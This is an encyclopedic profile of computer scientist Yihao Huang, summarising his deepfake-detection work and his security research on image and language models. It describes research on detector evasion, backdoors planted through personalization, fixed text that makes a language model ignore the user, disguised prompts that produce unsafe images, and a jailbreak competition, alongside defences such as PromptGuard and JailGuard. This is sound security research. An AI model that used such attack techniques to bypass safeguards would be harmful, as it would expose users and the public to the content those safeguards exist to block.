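# Yihao Huang: career and research in deepfake forensics and generative-model security

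## Training, affiliations and collaborators

Yihao Huang (黄怿豪) is a computer scientist who works on deepfakes and on the security of AI models that generate images and text. Huang received a PhD from East China Normal University (ECNU) in Shanghai in 2022 and then worked at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. Papers from August 2025 list a newer affiliation, the National University of Singapore (NUS). Huang and co-authors have built detectors for fake faces and have also found ways for fake faces to evade detectors. Since 2023 they have also studied both attacks and defences for image generators and language models.

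### Terms

A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording that a neural network has synthesised or altered to pass as real. Huang's early deepfake papers deal mainly with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which pair an image generator with a second network that learns to tell the generator's output from real images. The two networks train against each other, so the fakes improve as the second network does.

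The generator in a GAN enlarges a small grid of values into a full picture, a step called upsampling. *FakeLocator* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways of doing this: filling the new positions with zeros, calculating them from neighbouring pixels, or using a transposed convolution, which spreads each value over a patch of the larger grid. According to the paper, each method leaves a texture that a real photograph is unlikely to contain, and a detector can look for that texture. In a fakeness map, the brightness of each pixel shows how strongly the software altered that pixel. The team makes its reference maps by comparing a fake with the real photograph it was made from.

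Diffusion models generate images in a different way. During training, a program buries real images in random noise by degrees. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, give the standard formula, which in simplified notation is:

noisy image = √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise

Here a falls from near 1 to near 0 over the steps, so the original fades out. A network learns to predict the added noise from the noisy version by minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and the true noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion or DALL·E, produces an image from a written description (the prompt), usually with a diffusion model that takes the prompt as an extra input at every step.

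The remaining terms concern attacks. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Researchers usually set a numerical limit on the change. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, use a common limit under which no pixel value may move by more than 10/255 of its range, or about 4%. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its safeguards exist to block, and anyone who can type into the model can attempt one. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants by changing the model itself, and it appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular word in the prompt.

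### From requirements tools to deepfakes

The best dated source for Huang's career is dblp, a computer science bibliography that groups papers by author. As of 28 August 2025, its entry for *Yihao Huang 0001* lists a 2022 PhD from the Shanghai Key Lab of Trustworthy Computing at East China Normal University (ECNU) and an affiliation with the School of Computer Science and Engineering at Nanyang Technological University (NTU).

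Huang's first papers were on requirements engineering rather than deepfakes. This part of software engineering involves writing down what a system must do before anyone builds it. Contradictions are easy to miss when requirements are written in ordinary prose. For example, one engineer might write that the landing gear must stay locked above a certain speed, and another that it must drop whenever the pilot pulls a lever, and the conflict could go unnoticed until late in testing. Requirements tools typically have engineers write each requirement in a restricted form with one exact meaning, then turn the requirements into a mathematical model and search it for contradictions and missing cases.

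Prema (2019) is a tool for editing, modelling and analysing requirements, and Huang is the first of its eight authors. FREPA (2020) applies an automated, formal (mathematically exact) method to aircraft control, and Huang is the fourth of its eleven authors. A third paper, also from 2019, covers requirements for embedded control software, which runs inside machines.

Huang kept writing with several co-authors from these papers after the change of subject. Weikai Miao, who led the embedded-software paper and co-wrote both Prema and FREPA, also co-wrote the first version of FakeLocator in 2020 and a text-to-image jailbreak paper in 2025. Geguang Pu, who also co-wrote Prema and FREPA, has been a more regular collaborator, listed on 38 of the 81 entries in the August 2025 dblp record, including most of the papers Huang led. Jiayi Zhu, another Prema author, was still publishing with Huang from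 ECNU six years later.

Huang changed subjects quickly. In December 2019, the month the Prema team posted its preprint, Huang also appeared on *Amora*, a preprint about an adversarial attack that works by morphing. Run Wang was its first author, and the others included Felix Juefei-Xu, Lei Ma, Xiaofei Xie and Yang Liu. *Amora* is the earliest dated record of the group behind most of the deepfake work. dblp lists five conference papers by Huang for 2020, and only FREPA comes from the old line of research. Of the other four, Wang led *Amora*, *FakeSpotter* on fake faces and *DeepSonar* on fake voices, while Huang led *FakePolisher*, a method for making deepfakes harder to detect.

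Qing Guo began collaborating with Huang in May 2020, with the *DeepSonar* preprint, and became one of Huang's most frequent co-authors. In March 2021, Juefei-Xu, Wang, Huang, Guo, Ma and Liu posted a survey of the field, *Countering Malicious DeepFakes*, and a computer vision journal published it the following year.

### The move to Singapore

Author affiliations show that Huang was working with people at NTU well before joining them. The first FakeLocator preprint dates from January 2020. A revised version, which cites papers from 2021, still lists Huang at ECNU, with Liu and Guo at NTU and Juefei-Xu at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Huang and colleagues acknowledge funding from Chinese state research programmes and Singapore's National Research Foundation.

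The table shows that note alongside two later ones, from the texture paper (June 2024) and *Seeing It Before It Happens* (August 2025). A dash means the person is not an author of the paper. A\*STAR is Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research.

| Author | FakeLocator, revised version | June 2024 | August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yihao Huang | ECNU | NTU | NUS |
| Geguang Pu | ECNU | ECNU | ECNU |
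| Yang Liu | NTU | NTU | – |
| Qing Guo | NTU | A\*STAR | – |
| Felix Juefei-Xu | Alibaba | New York University | – |
| Ming Hu | – | NTU | – |
| Xiaojun Jia | – | NTU | – |

Guo and Juefei-Xu both changed employers during this period but kept writing papers with Huang. Yang Liu is the most frequent co-author in the group, appearing on 65 of Huang's 81 dblp entries, the first from December 2019 and the latest from 2025.

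Around the time of the move, Huang also began working with new collaborators on new subjects. Huang's first preprint with Ming Hu, from October 2022, concerns federated learning, in which many devices train one model without pooling their data. Several more papers on that subject followed. Tianlin Li first appears as a co-author in May 2023, on a test of how robust an image-segmentation model is. Li then led a paper with Huang on repairing unfairness in neural networks and co-wrote papers on backdoors and jailbreaks in text-to-image models. Xiaojun Jia first appears as a co-author in December 2023 and led a 2024 paper with Huang on jailbreaking language models.

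It is unclear how long Huang spent at NTU. Huang's doctorate dates from 2022 and the first firm NTU address from June 2024, so the job probably began between those dates. Huang moved to NUS between June 2024 and August 2025. Yang and colleagues list Huang at NUS beside Jin Song Dong, and *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also lists Huang at NUS, with different co-authors. The second paper was on the programme of a security conference in San Diego in February 2026, so its NUS address is the latest on record.

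No public record found so far names Huang's doctoral supervisor. Pu is the obvious guess, given how early and how often the two have published together, but co-authorship doesn't confirm it. There is also no source for Huang's job title at NTU or NUS, the exact dates of either post, or the position Huang holds at the end of 2026. Huang may well have moved as a postdoctoral fellow, but this is only an inference from how often researchers do so soon after a PhD.

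### Shared names and author lists

At least six other researchers publish as Yihao Huang, according to dblp. One is in electrical engineering at Duke University, one in geography at Jiangxi Normal University and one at Tencent's robotics laboratory. Bibliographies sometimes attribute papers to the wrong Yihao Huang.

This Yihao Huang's papers were apparently split between two dblp entries in 2024. On 20 June 2024 the main entry, *Yihao Huang 0001*, gave ECNU as the only affiliation and listed the Yihao Huang at NTU as another person. Three weeks later the NTU entry, *Yihao Huang 0006*, held five preprints, including one on detecting deepfakes made with diffusion models and two on jailbreaks. By August 2025 all five were in the main entry. The merger looks right, because Liu and Jia are co-authors of all five, and Pu and Juefei-Xu, both collaborators since the ECNU years, are co-authors of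 two. The number 0006 now belongs to the Yihao Huang at Tencent, so old references to it lead to the wrong person.

The Rankless profile of Yihao Huang, which draws on the open database OpenAlex, lists 46 papers and 458 citations. The listed co-authors include Guo, Liu and Juefei-Xu, but twelve of the papers are in molecular biology, and the journals include *Food Chemistry*. The profile therefore almost certainly combines this Huang's work with that of at least one namesake, and its citation count is not a useful measure of either.

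An ORCID number is the usual way to identify a single researcher regardless of name. The author index csauthors gives Huang's as 0000-0002-5784-770X on its page *Yihao Huang*, along with a count of at least 72 papers between 2019 and 2025. dblp has 81 entries. Both totals include some duplicates. dblp's is higher partly because it counts a preprint and its published version separately, while csauthors counts FakeLocator twice because its title changed between preprint and journal.

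Even a correct list of Huang's papers reveals little about who did the work. By convention in much of computer science, the first author did the largest share and the last is a senior colleague, but Huang's papers show how loosely this can hold. The January 2022 preprint of *ALA*, an attack that alters the lightness of an image, lists Liangru Sun first and Huang third. The 2023 conference version lists Huang first and Sun second. *FakeLocator* had nine authors as a preprint and five in the journal. Five of the original nine, including Miao and Run Wang, were no longer listed, and Guo had joined. A preprint on backdoors in text-to-image models had three authors in May 2023 and nine when what seems to be the same work came out under a new title in 2024. Some of these changes may reflect work on revisions, but the reasons can't be determined from the author lists.

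Huang is thirty-fourth of 82 authors on a 2025 survey of language-model safety. The survey counts as one entry in the dblp record, the same as the 2019 paper on embedded control software, which has five authors.

The choice of corresponding author, the person who answers questions about a paper, is slightly more informative. Huang was first author of both FakeLocator and the texture paper, but the corresponding authors were Guo and Pu on FakeLocator and Jia on the texture paper. On *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Fan Yang is first author and Huang shares the corresponding role with Kailong Wang of Huazhong University of Science and Technology. Senior researchers often take that role, so Huang may have begun to direct other people's projects by 2025, though one paper is weak evidence of this.

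## Experiments on detecting and locating deepfakes

Most deepfake detectors of 2020 classified each image only as real or fake. FakeLocator, by Huang and colleagues, also marks which parts of a face were altered, by looking for traces of upsampling. This helps investigators because a program that adds glasses or a smile leaves most of the photograph close to the original.

### Why upsampling leaves a pattern

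In an example one-dimensional transposed convolution, the input is four values, all equal to 1. The kernel, the set of weights that spreads each value over the larger output, is (1, 1, 1). The stride is 2, so each copy of the kernel starts two places after the previous one. Each copy is three places wide, so neighbouring copies overlap by one place, where their values add up.

| Output position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
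| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | | | | |
| From input 2 | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | | |
| From input 3 | | | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| From input 4 | | | | | | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The flat input produces an alternating output. In an image, this happens along both rows and columns, producing a faint checkerboard. A real generator learns its weights and can soften the pattern, but traces usually remain.

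Interpolation leaves a subtler trace. Doubling the row 1, 3, 2 by linear interpolation gives 1, 2, 3, 2.5, 2. Each inserted value is halfway between its neighbours, so the slope never changes at an inserted position. A simple filter can detect this regularity. Ordinary photo software also interpolates when it enlarges a picture, so the trace alone doesn't prove that an image is fake. Of the seven GANs that Huang and colleagues examined, six use transposed convolution and one, IcGAN, uses interpolation.

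### How FakeLocator works

The network learns from examples, so it needs a correct fakeness map for every training image. The team takes a real photograph and its altered version, subtracts one from the other pixel by pixel, ignores the sign, converts the result to grey and divides by 255:

fakeness = grey(|real − fake|) / 255

A pixel with a grey difference of 51 therefore scores 0.2. An untouched photograph gets a map of zeros. A face generated entirely by a GAN has no original to subtract, so the team gives it a map of ones.

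Earlier methods turned the difference into a yes-or-no map by choosing a threshold. Huang and colleagues argue that no single threshold works for every image, and their grey map doesn't need one. They give the example of two photographs in which the same GAN turned the hair blond. A threshold of 0.2 works better for the first, because 0.1 also marks the eyes and mouth, but 0.1 works better for the second. A threshold can also erase an edit from the map if the edit is slight enough.

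The network has an encoder, which compresses the image into a small set of features, and a decoder, which expands those features into a predicted map. The team started from DeepLabv3, a network for outlining objects in photographs, and trained it further to minimize the average absolute difference between the predicted map and the correct one. A small classifier attached to the encoder labels the whole image real or fake.

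An earlier method by Dang and colleagues produced a 19 × 19 map for a 299 × 299 image. Each value covers a block of roughly 16 × 16 pixels, which is too coarse to trace the rim of a pair of glasses. FakeLocator gives a value for every pixel. Huang and colleagues call this full resolution, although they first resize every image to 224 × 224, so a large photograph still loses detail.

A network trained on one kind of fake often fails on another, and three further parts of the method address this.

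The first is face parsing, which divides a face into labelled regions such as hair, nose and mouth. GANs that edit faces disturb pixels all over the image, then use information from the original to repair the areas they weren't meant to change. This repair weakens the upsampling trace in those areas. During training, FakeLocator therefore gives extra weight to the region of the edited attribute and blurs the region's edges so that nearby pixels also get some weight. It isn't given this region during testing.

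The second part changes data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of training images for variety. Huang and colleagues augment only the real images because they want the network to learn how widely real photographs vary and to treat anything outside that range as fake.

The third is single sample clustering, for fakes from an unfamiliar generator. Instead of using the classifier, the team takes the encoder's features for a batch of images and sorts them into two groups without labels. One labelled image then shows which group is fake. The method needs a batch, so it can't judge a single image.

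### FakeLocator's scores

The real faces came from CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of celebrities, and FFHQ, whose 70,000 portraits are more varied. IcGAN, AttGAN, StarGAN and STGAN supplied edited faces, PGGAN and StyleGAN2 supplied wholly synthetic ones, and StyleGAN supplied both. The team also used the public deepfake collections FaceForensics++, DFFD, UADFV and Celeb-DF.

The team compared how well FakeLocator locates fake regions with the performance of a method by Dang and colleagues and a later one by Chai and colleagues that examines small patches. One of the scores, overlap, is the area that both the predicted and correct maps mark as fake divided by the area that either marks, with 1 being a perfect score.

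| Test images | FakeLocator | Dang and colleagues | Chai and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaceApp edits | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| StarGAN edits | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| FaceForensics++ face swaps | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| PGGAN whole faces | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

FakeLocator did best on every kind of partial edit, but its overlap with the correct region was never more than about half. The near-perfect scores on PGGAN mean little, because the correct map for a wholly synthetic face is plain white, and any network that recognizes the face as fake can produce that. Calculating overlap also requires a threshold (0.1 here), which the grey map was meant to avoid, and Huang and colleagues warn that the score depends on it. Cosine similarity, which compares the grey maps directly, gives the same ranking on StarGAN edits: 0.84 for FakeLocator, 0.75 for Chai and colleagues and 0.53 for Dang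 and colleagues.

FakeLocator was less impressive when used only to detect fakes. It classified every UADFV image correctly, as did the existing detector CNNDetection. On Celeb-DF, its accuracy was 93.0%, compared with 99.9% for CNNDetection. The authors call the two comparable, but FakeLocator wrongly flagged about one in seven real images as fake.

The team also trained one model on all seven GANs and all their edits, using 64,000 fake and 64,000 real images. In the reported tests, it was more than 99% accurate on every kind of edited face. Its accuracy was lower on wholly synthetic faces, at 97.8% for PGGAN, 92.1% for StyleGAN and 85.5% for StyleGAN2, the newest of the seven.

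To check that the network wasn't just memorizing where hair and mouths usually are, Huang and colleagues cut each fake image into four pieces and shuffled them. Scores fell only a little. They then damaged 1,000 fake images with compression, blur, noise or reduced resolution. Performance declined steadily as resolution dropped, but fell mainly at extreme levels of the other three kinds of damage. These tests used only fake images, so they don't show how often FakeLocator would flag a blurry but genuine photograph.

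### Unfamiliar edits and generators

FakeLocator performed worst on fakes unlike its training images. A model trained on bald faces from STGAN was 99.4% accurate on other STGAN bald faces and 97.3% accurate on bald faces from AttGAN. Its accuracy fell to 51.3% on AttGAN faces with black hair and 51.9% on those with added glasses.

Face parsing improved accuracy on types of edits the model had not been trained on. Without it, a model trained on STGAN's blond-hair edits was 23.7% accurate on black-hair edits, 58.8% on brown-hair edits and 44.8% on smile edits. With it, accuracy rose to 67.0%, 85.9% and 75.2%.

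The results for unfamiliar generators are less consistent. The next table shows accuracy when the training and test images were different kinds of fakes. FaceForensics++ contains face swaps, StarGAN edits facial attributes, and StyleGAN and PGGAN are used here to generate whole faces.

| Trained on | Tested on | No augmentation | Real images augmented | With clustering as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
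| FaceForensics++ | StarGAN | 49.0% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| FaceForensics++ | StyleGAN | 36.3% | 50.0% | 85.4% |
| FaceForensics++ | PGGAN | 36.9% | 50.0% | 97.5% |
| StarGAN | FaceForensics++ | 42.5% | 44.9% | 81.7% |
| StyleGAN | FaceForensics++ | 45.2% | 45.2% | 81.7% |
| PGGAN | FaceForensics++ | 44.8% | 45.1% | 67.6% |

Clustering accounts for most of the accuracy gains in this table. In five of the six rows, augmenting the real images left accuracy at or below 50%. Models transferred much better among StarGAN, StyleGAN and PGGAN, reaching at least 98.9% accuracy without special measures. This fits the idea that those three generators leave similar traces and face swaps leave different ones.

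Two GANs that make the same edit can still differ too much for a model trained on one to detect the other's fakes. For a model trained on AttGAN's bald faces and tested on STGAN's, augmenting the real images raised accuracy from 73.2% to 95.4%. Augmenting both real and fake images lowered it to 64.1%, which supports Huang and colleagues' reasoning. When they repeated the test with blond and brown hair, accuracy went from 50.0% to 50.2%, and the model missed at least 99% of the fakes in both cases. They count these two results among their improvements, but in practice the method failed in these tests.

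### FakeSpotter and DeepSonar

*FakeSpotter* (Wang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2019), one of two detectors from Run Wang's projects, passes each image through an existing face-recognition network and counts how many neurons in each layer respond more strongly than that layer's average. A small classifier then uses these counts to classify the face as real or fake. FakeSpotter averaged 90.6% accuracy across four types of fake face, but only 68.2% on the videos from Facebook's deepfake detection competition.

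*DeepSonar* (2020) applies the idea to voices, using a speaker-recognition network. One version counts active neurons, and another records the five strongest responses in each layer. Wang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 98.1% on three collections of English and Chinese speech. Adding wind or rain noise lowered performance by nearly 25%, a serious weakness for a tool meant to check phone calls or outdoor recordings.

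### Detection as a contest

The group's survey, *Countering Malicious DeepFakes* (Juefei-Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), explains why scores like these go out of date. It reviews more than 318 papers, about 78% of them from the previous two years, and describes a contest in which developers want new generators to get past the latest detectors, and others then build detectors to catch those generators. The survey covers evasion of detectors as a separate topic, alongside generation and detection. It also ranks generators by Elo rating, the system used for chess players, with each published test of a detector against a generator counting towards the score.

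*FakePolisher* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) and a later paper by the group showed that a forger can defeat detectors that rely on upsampling traces. *FakeLocator* cites both results in its conclusion and acknowledges that they pose a new challenge to its method. The group had therefore found a serious weakness in its own approach before the journal version of *FakeLocator* came out in 2022.

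A high score on untouched fakes is a poor guide to how a detector will perform against someone trying to fool it. Huang and colleagues call for more general-purpose detection. *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020), a survey, found that most detectors assumed an opponent who never adapts. It questions whether examining the content alone can keep up, and recommends developing other safeguards as well. A detector that draws on several unrelated clues should at least be harder to fool than one that depends on a single trace, and its builders can test it against deliberate evasion before releasing it.

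### Diffusion images

Diffusion models caused a different problem for these detectors, even when forgers made no attempt to evade them. According to *The Tug-of-War Between Deepfake Generation and Detection* (2024), the frequency patterns typical of GAN images are noticeably absent from diffusion images. Detectors that relied on those patterns therefore had little to detect. In tests for *Diffusion Deepfake* (2024), existing detectors struggled with diffusion-generated fakes, but training on more varied images helped.

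Huang's group responded with a detector called TOFE (text modality-oriented feature extraction). In *Text Modality Oriented Image Feature Extraction for Detecting Diffusion-based DeepFake*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) first tested two standard image-analysis networks, ResNet and CLIP, on fakes from ten types of diffusion model. They compared low-level features, which capture fine detail, with high-level features, which capture what the picture shows. Neither kind was always better at separating real images from fakes, so the team looked for a representation that would contain both.

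They found one in the way text-to-image models handle prompts. Such a model converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that steers the generation. The prompt "a dog" fits countless pictures, but an embedding can take values that no written prompt would produce, and these can describe one picture in detail. TOFE searches for the embedding that best reproduces the image under examination:

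1. Stable Diffusion compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers, z.
2. The program adds one step of noise to z.
3. The model removes the noise, guided at first by the embedding of an empty prompt, which gives an approximate copy, z*.
4. The program adjusts the embedding to reduce the squared difference between z and z*, and repeats this ten times.

A four-layer classifier then decides from the final embedding whether the image is real. The researchers trained it on 30,000 real images and 30,000 fakes from three types of diffusion model, then tested it on all ten types. TOFE averaged 97.5% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for DIRE, the best earlier detector in the comparison, and 86.2% for UFD, which is based on CLIP. On the seven types absent from training, TOFE's lowest score was 93.5%, for Stable Diffusion 2. It also reached 96.9% on GAN images, although it had not trained on any.

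Much of this success may not depend on the embedding search. When Yang and colleagues gave the same classifier a simple combination of CLIP's low-level and high-level features, it averaged 96.3%. The search added 1.2 percentage points but took about 0.6 seconds per image, while CLIP needed about 0.02 seconds to extract either kind of feature. The researchers acknowledge that the search is slow and say they can't yet explain in theory why the method works.

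TOFE performed worse on damaged images. Its average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images, was 99.7% on clean images. Random guessing would score about 50% on these balanced test sets. The authors report only that the score stayed above 70% under mild noise, blur, cropping or compression, and above 50% under severe damage. Pictures on social media have usually been compressed and often cropped, so the clean-image score probably overstates how well TOFE would perform there.

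All these figures are out of date. The ten types of diffusion model in the TOFE tests date from 2023 or earlier, and newer generators have replaced them. *Ensemble Deep Learning Approaches for AI-Altered Video Detection* (2026) describes diffusion models as the main technique for making deepfake videos, a role GANs used to have.

*AdaptPrompt* (2025) notes that almost all large training collections for detectors still consisted of GAN images. A detector can classify every training image correctly by learning the regular frequency peaks that GANs leave, but this shortcut fails on diffusion images. The authors built a replacement from 100,000 Stable Diffusion images and 100,000 real ones. Both halves show the same 20 kinds of object in the same proportions, so a detector can't identify the fakes by what they depict. They report that detectors trained on this collection generalized better to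 other generators.

Deepfakes are even harder to detect in video with sound. In *Beyond Face Swapping*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled a large collection of digital people generated by diffusion models. They found that existing detectors had clear limitations on this collection and that their own detector did better.

Detectors in 2026 can therefore do well on diffusion images that resemble their training data, but they remain unreliable on output from new generators. Their accuracy can't be summarized in a single figure because research teams often build their own test sets. *Deepfake Detection Generalization with Diffusion Noise* (Qi, Hou and colleagues, 2026) still describes unfamiliar generators as a growing difficulty. Like TOFE, its detector uses an existing diffusion model, but only to guide training. The paper reports better results on unseen generators than earlier methods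 achieved, with no extra computation when checking an image.

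## Security tests of generative models and the defences built in response

Huang's early attack papers, such as FakePolisher, targeted detectors and other systems that recognize images. In May 2023, Huang, Guo and Juefei-Xu posted a preprint on attacking generative models.

dblp lists Huang as first author of three attack papers from this period. The May 2023 preprint, published in 2024 at the AI conference AAAI, showed that personalization, which teaches an image model a new object from a few pictures, could also plant a backdoor. A May 2024 preprint, published at the language-processing conference ACL in 2025, showed that one fixed piece of text could make a language model ignore a user's request and give an answer chosen by the attacker. An August 2024 preprint, published at AAAI in 2025, showed that a prompt could read as harmless and still produce an unsafe picture. Jia led a fourth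 paper, posted in May 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, which showed that automated searches could find jailbreaks for language models more efficiently than before.

### How attack tests work

A tester first decides how much of the model the attacker can see. In a white-box test, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which change to an input will do the most damage. In a black-box test, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, as with most commercial services. Huang's August 2024 study, *Perception-Guided Jailbreak Against Text-to-Image Models* (2025), tested six systems, some open-source and some commercial, with thousands of prompts. Testing several systems helps show whether an attack exploits a common weakness or a quirk of one model.

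Tests usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden output. This rate depends heavily on who or what judges the outputs. In *From Concepts to Interactions* (2026), an attack succeeds if a chosen detector flags the image, so the detector's mistakes affect the score. *PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used two automatic judges on images from an unprotected model. For violent prompts, the first rated 30.0% of the images unsafe and the second 43.7%. For political prompts, the first rated 36.2% unsafe and the second 21.8%.

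AI Singapore, a national research programme, and the CyberSG R&D Programme Office organized the Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs to find weaknesses in language models and encourage better defences. Track 1, on attacks, ran from July to September 2024, and a second track, on defences, was due to start in January 2025. *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs Track 1* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Huang is second of the paper's 30 authors and is listed at NTU, as are Jia and Liu. It is unclear whether Huang also helped to run the contest.

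Teams built programs to make language models produce 85 kinds of unwanted response. In the first round, they knew the 50 target behaviours and two of the three models. In the second, the organizers ran the finalists' programs on 35 undisclosed behaviours and three models, of which the teams knew only Llama 2. The ranking used the harmonic mean of the success rates, which penalizes attacks that work on only some models. For example, rates of 80%, 20% and 50% have an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 36%.

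One team's success rate on Llama 2 fell from 62% in the first round to under 6% in the second. Another team's rate was 11% on Llama 2 in the second round but 60% and 71% on the two secret models. Five reviewers who checked the winning team's results by hand gave scores ranging from 52% to 95%.

Scores also go out of date because companies retrain their models and change the filters around them. A published attack may work poorly on a particular version of a model. In *JailGuard*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) generated 300 prompts with one known method, and only two passed their check for a successful attack.

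### PromptGuard

PromptGuard, a defence Huang co-authored, imitates a system prompt, the set of standing instructions that companies often give a language model for every conversation. Text-to-image models have no separate place for such instructions, so PromptGuard adds a soft prompt, a short list of numbers, to the embedding of every user's prompt. Training can adjust these numbers freely because they don't have to correspond to real words.

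Yuan and colleagues trained separate soft prompts for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content:

1. They collected malicious prompts and the unsafe images that these produced.
2. They used image-editing software to make a safe version of each picture, changing as little else as possible.
3. They added noise to both versions and had the image model predict it, with the soft prompt attached.
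4. They adjusted only the soft prompt, leaving the model's own weights alone, to make the predictions fit the safe version better and the unsafe one worse.
5. They joined the four finished soft prompts and attached them to every request.

In simplified notation, training on malicious prompts minimizes:

loss = (1 − λ) × error on safe version − λ × error on unsafe version

The error is the gap between the predicted and actual noise. A larger λ pushes the model more strongly away from unsafe images. For harmless prompts, the team minimized the ordinary prediction error so that the soft prompt would have little effect on them.

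The table compares PromptGuard with four other defences and with unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4. The safety filter blacks out finished images that it classifies as unsafe. UCE and SafeGen change the image model itself, and POSI uses a language model to rewrite the prompt. A higher CLIP score means that images match harmless prompts better.

| Method | Unsafe images | Unsafe images under attack | CLIP score | Seconds per image |
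| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 39.21% | 60.47% | 26.52 | 1.38 |
| Safety filter | 22.34% | 21.44% | 26.46 | 1.39 |
| UCE | 12.54% | 6.03% | 25.35 | 6.03 |
| SafeGen | 23.92% | 11.73% | 26.56 | 1.41 |
| POSI | 27.88% | 28.65% | 25.00 | 6.15 |
| PromptGuard | 5.84% | 2.35% | 25.96 | 1.39 |

PromptGuard let through the fewest unsafe images, and the second automatic judge gave a similar figure, 6.18%. PromptGuard worked best on sexual content, cutting the unsafe share from 71.2% to 1.5%. It was less effective on political content, where 12.2% of images were still unsafe.

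Some of the paper's other claims are overstated. The "eight state-of-the-art defenses" in the comparison include the unprotected model. The authors describe PromptGuard as 3.8 times faster than earlier moderation methods, but the ordinary safety filter was just as fast. They also say its images matched harmless prompts better than those from the other seven protection methods, but three of those methods have higher CLIP scores in the paper's table.

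The attack tests used three existing sets of adversarial prompts, none of them produced by a method designed to defeat PromptGuard. An attacker who knew about the soft prompt might succeed more often. The defence is useful only to a company that runs the model on its own servers, since anyone with a private copy of Stable Diffusion could leave the soft prompt out.

Adding a category is fairly easy. When the team added a fifth soft prompt, for self-harm, the share of unsafe images in that category fell from 14.5% to 10.3%. The self-harm prompt alone left 23.5% unsafe, more than the original four prompts did, so the categories evidently overlap. Yuan and colleagues avoided a large human study because it would have exposed people to disturbing images, so the results depend on the two automatic judges.

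### Detecting unsafe images during generation

In August 2025, *Seeing It Before It Happens* introduced in-generation detection (IGD), a check that runs while the model is generating an image. It runs earlier than an image filter, which needs the finished image, and doesn't rely only on the prompt's wording, as a prompt filter does. Prompt filters are fast, but an attacker can disguise the wording.

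Yang and colleagues found that a diffusion model's noise predictions contain information about the picture before it is finished. In a small test, disguised and openly unsafe prompts had embeddings that looked different, but their predicted noise looked much the same. IGD therefore uses a small classifier to label the predicted noise safe or unsafe at step 5 of 50, and stops generation if it is unsafe.

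The team trained the classifier on 1,400 openly unsafe prompts in seven categories and 1,400 ordinary photo captions, but no disguised prompts. The next table averages the results for open and disguised prompts. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The last column shows how many safe prompts the detector would block if its threshold were set to catch 95% of unsafe ones.

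| Detector | Accuracy | AUROC | Safe prompts blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSFW-text-classifier | 64.97% | 60.71% | 90.59% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 61.78% | 91.03% | 39.61% |
| GuardT2I | 58.45% | 92.03% | 35.97% |
| IGD | 92.45% | 96.78% | 16.78% |

IGD had the best average on all three measures, but its lead in accuracy is misleadingly large, because GuardT2I ranked prompts nearly as well and lost accuracy mostly through a badly placed threshold. All seven rival detectors in the main comparison checked prompts rather than images, so the results don't show whether IGD can match a good image filter.

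Catching 95% of the openly unsafe prompts alone would mean blocking 26% of the safe ones, which is far too many for a public service. The safe examples were all photo captions, while the unsafe ones were prompts people wrote for image generators, so the classifier may have partly learned to distinguish these two styles of writing. The tests with disguised prompts covered only sexual content, and every model tested was a version of Stable Diffusion from 2022.

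Yang and colleagues believed that IGD was the first detector of its kind. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025), posted the same month, also uses the early steps of generation. It reports accuracy close to that of image filters with much less computation, which makes the general approach look more promising than IGD's results alone do.

Huang also worked on a detector for harmful images that uses scene graphs, which list the things in a picture, their attributes and how they relate to one another. *USD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference, describes the detector and lists Huang as seventh of nine authors. A scene graph can help when the harm lies in what one person is doing to another rather than in any single object. *VSG-Safe*, presented at the same conference in 2026, extends the idea to video by combining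 evidence from several frames.

### Detecting jailbreaks by altering the input

JailGuard protects language models, including those that accept images. The first version appeared in December 2023, and Huang is fourth of ten authors on the later journal version. The method assumes attacks are fragile. Adding a few stray characters can break a carefully built jailbreak but usually has little effect on the answer to a harmless question.

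JailGuard makes eight altered copies of each input, for example by inserting punctuation or by translating the text into another language and back. It sends all eight to the model and measures how similar each response is to every other. Each response then has a row of eight similarities, which the program rescales to add up to 1. To compare two rows, P and Q, it calculates their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

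D = sum of P × log(P / Q)

The divergence is zero when the rows are identical. In a simpler example with three responses, the first two are the same and the third has a similarity of 0.5 to each. The first row is (1, 1, 0.5), which becomes (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and the third becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). Their divergence is about 0.19, so JailGuard, whose limit for text is 0.02, would flag the input. JailGuard also flags any input for which the model refuses all eight copies.

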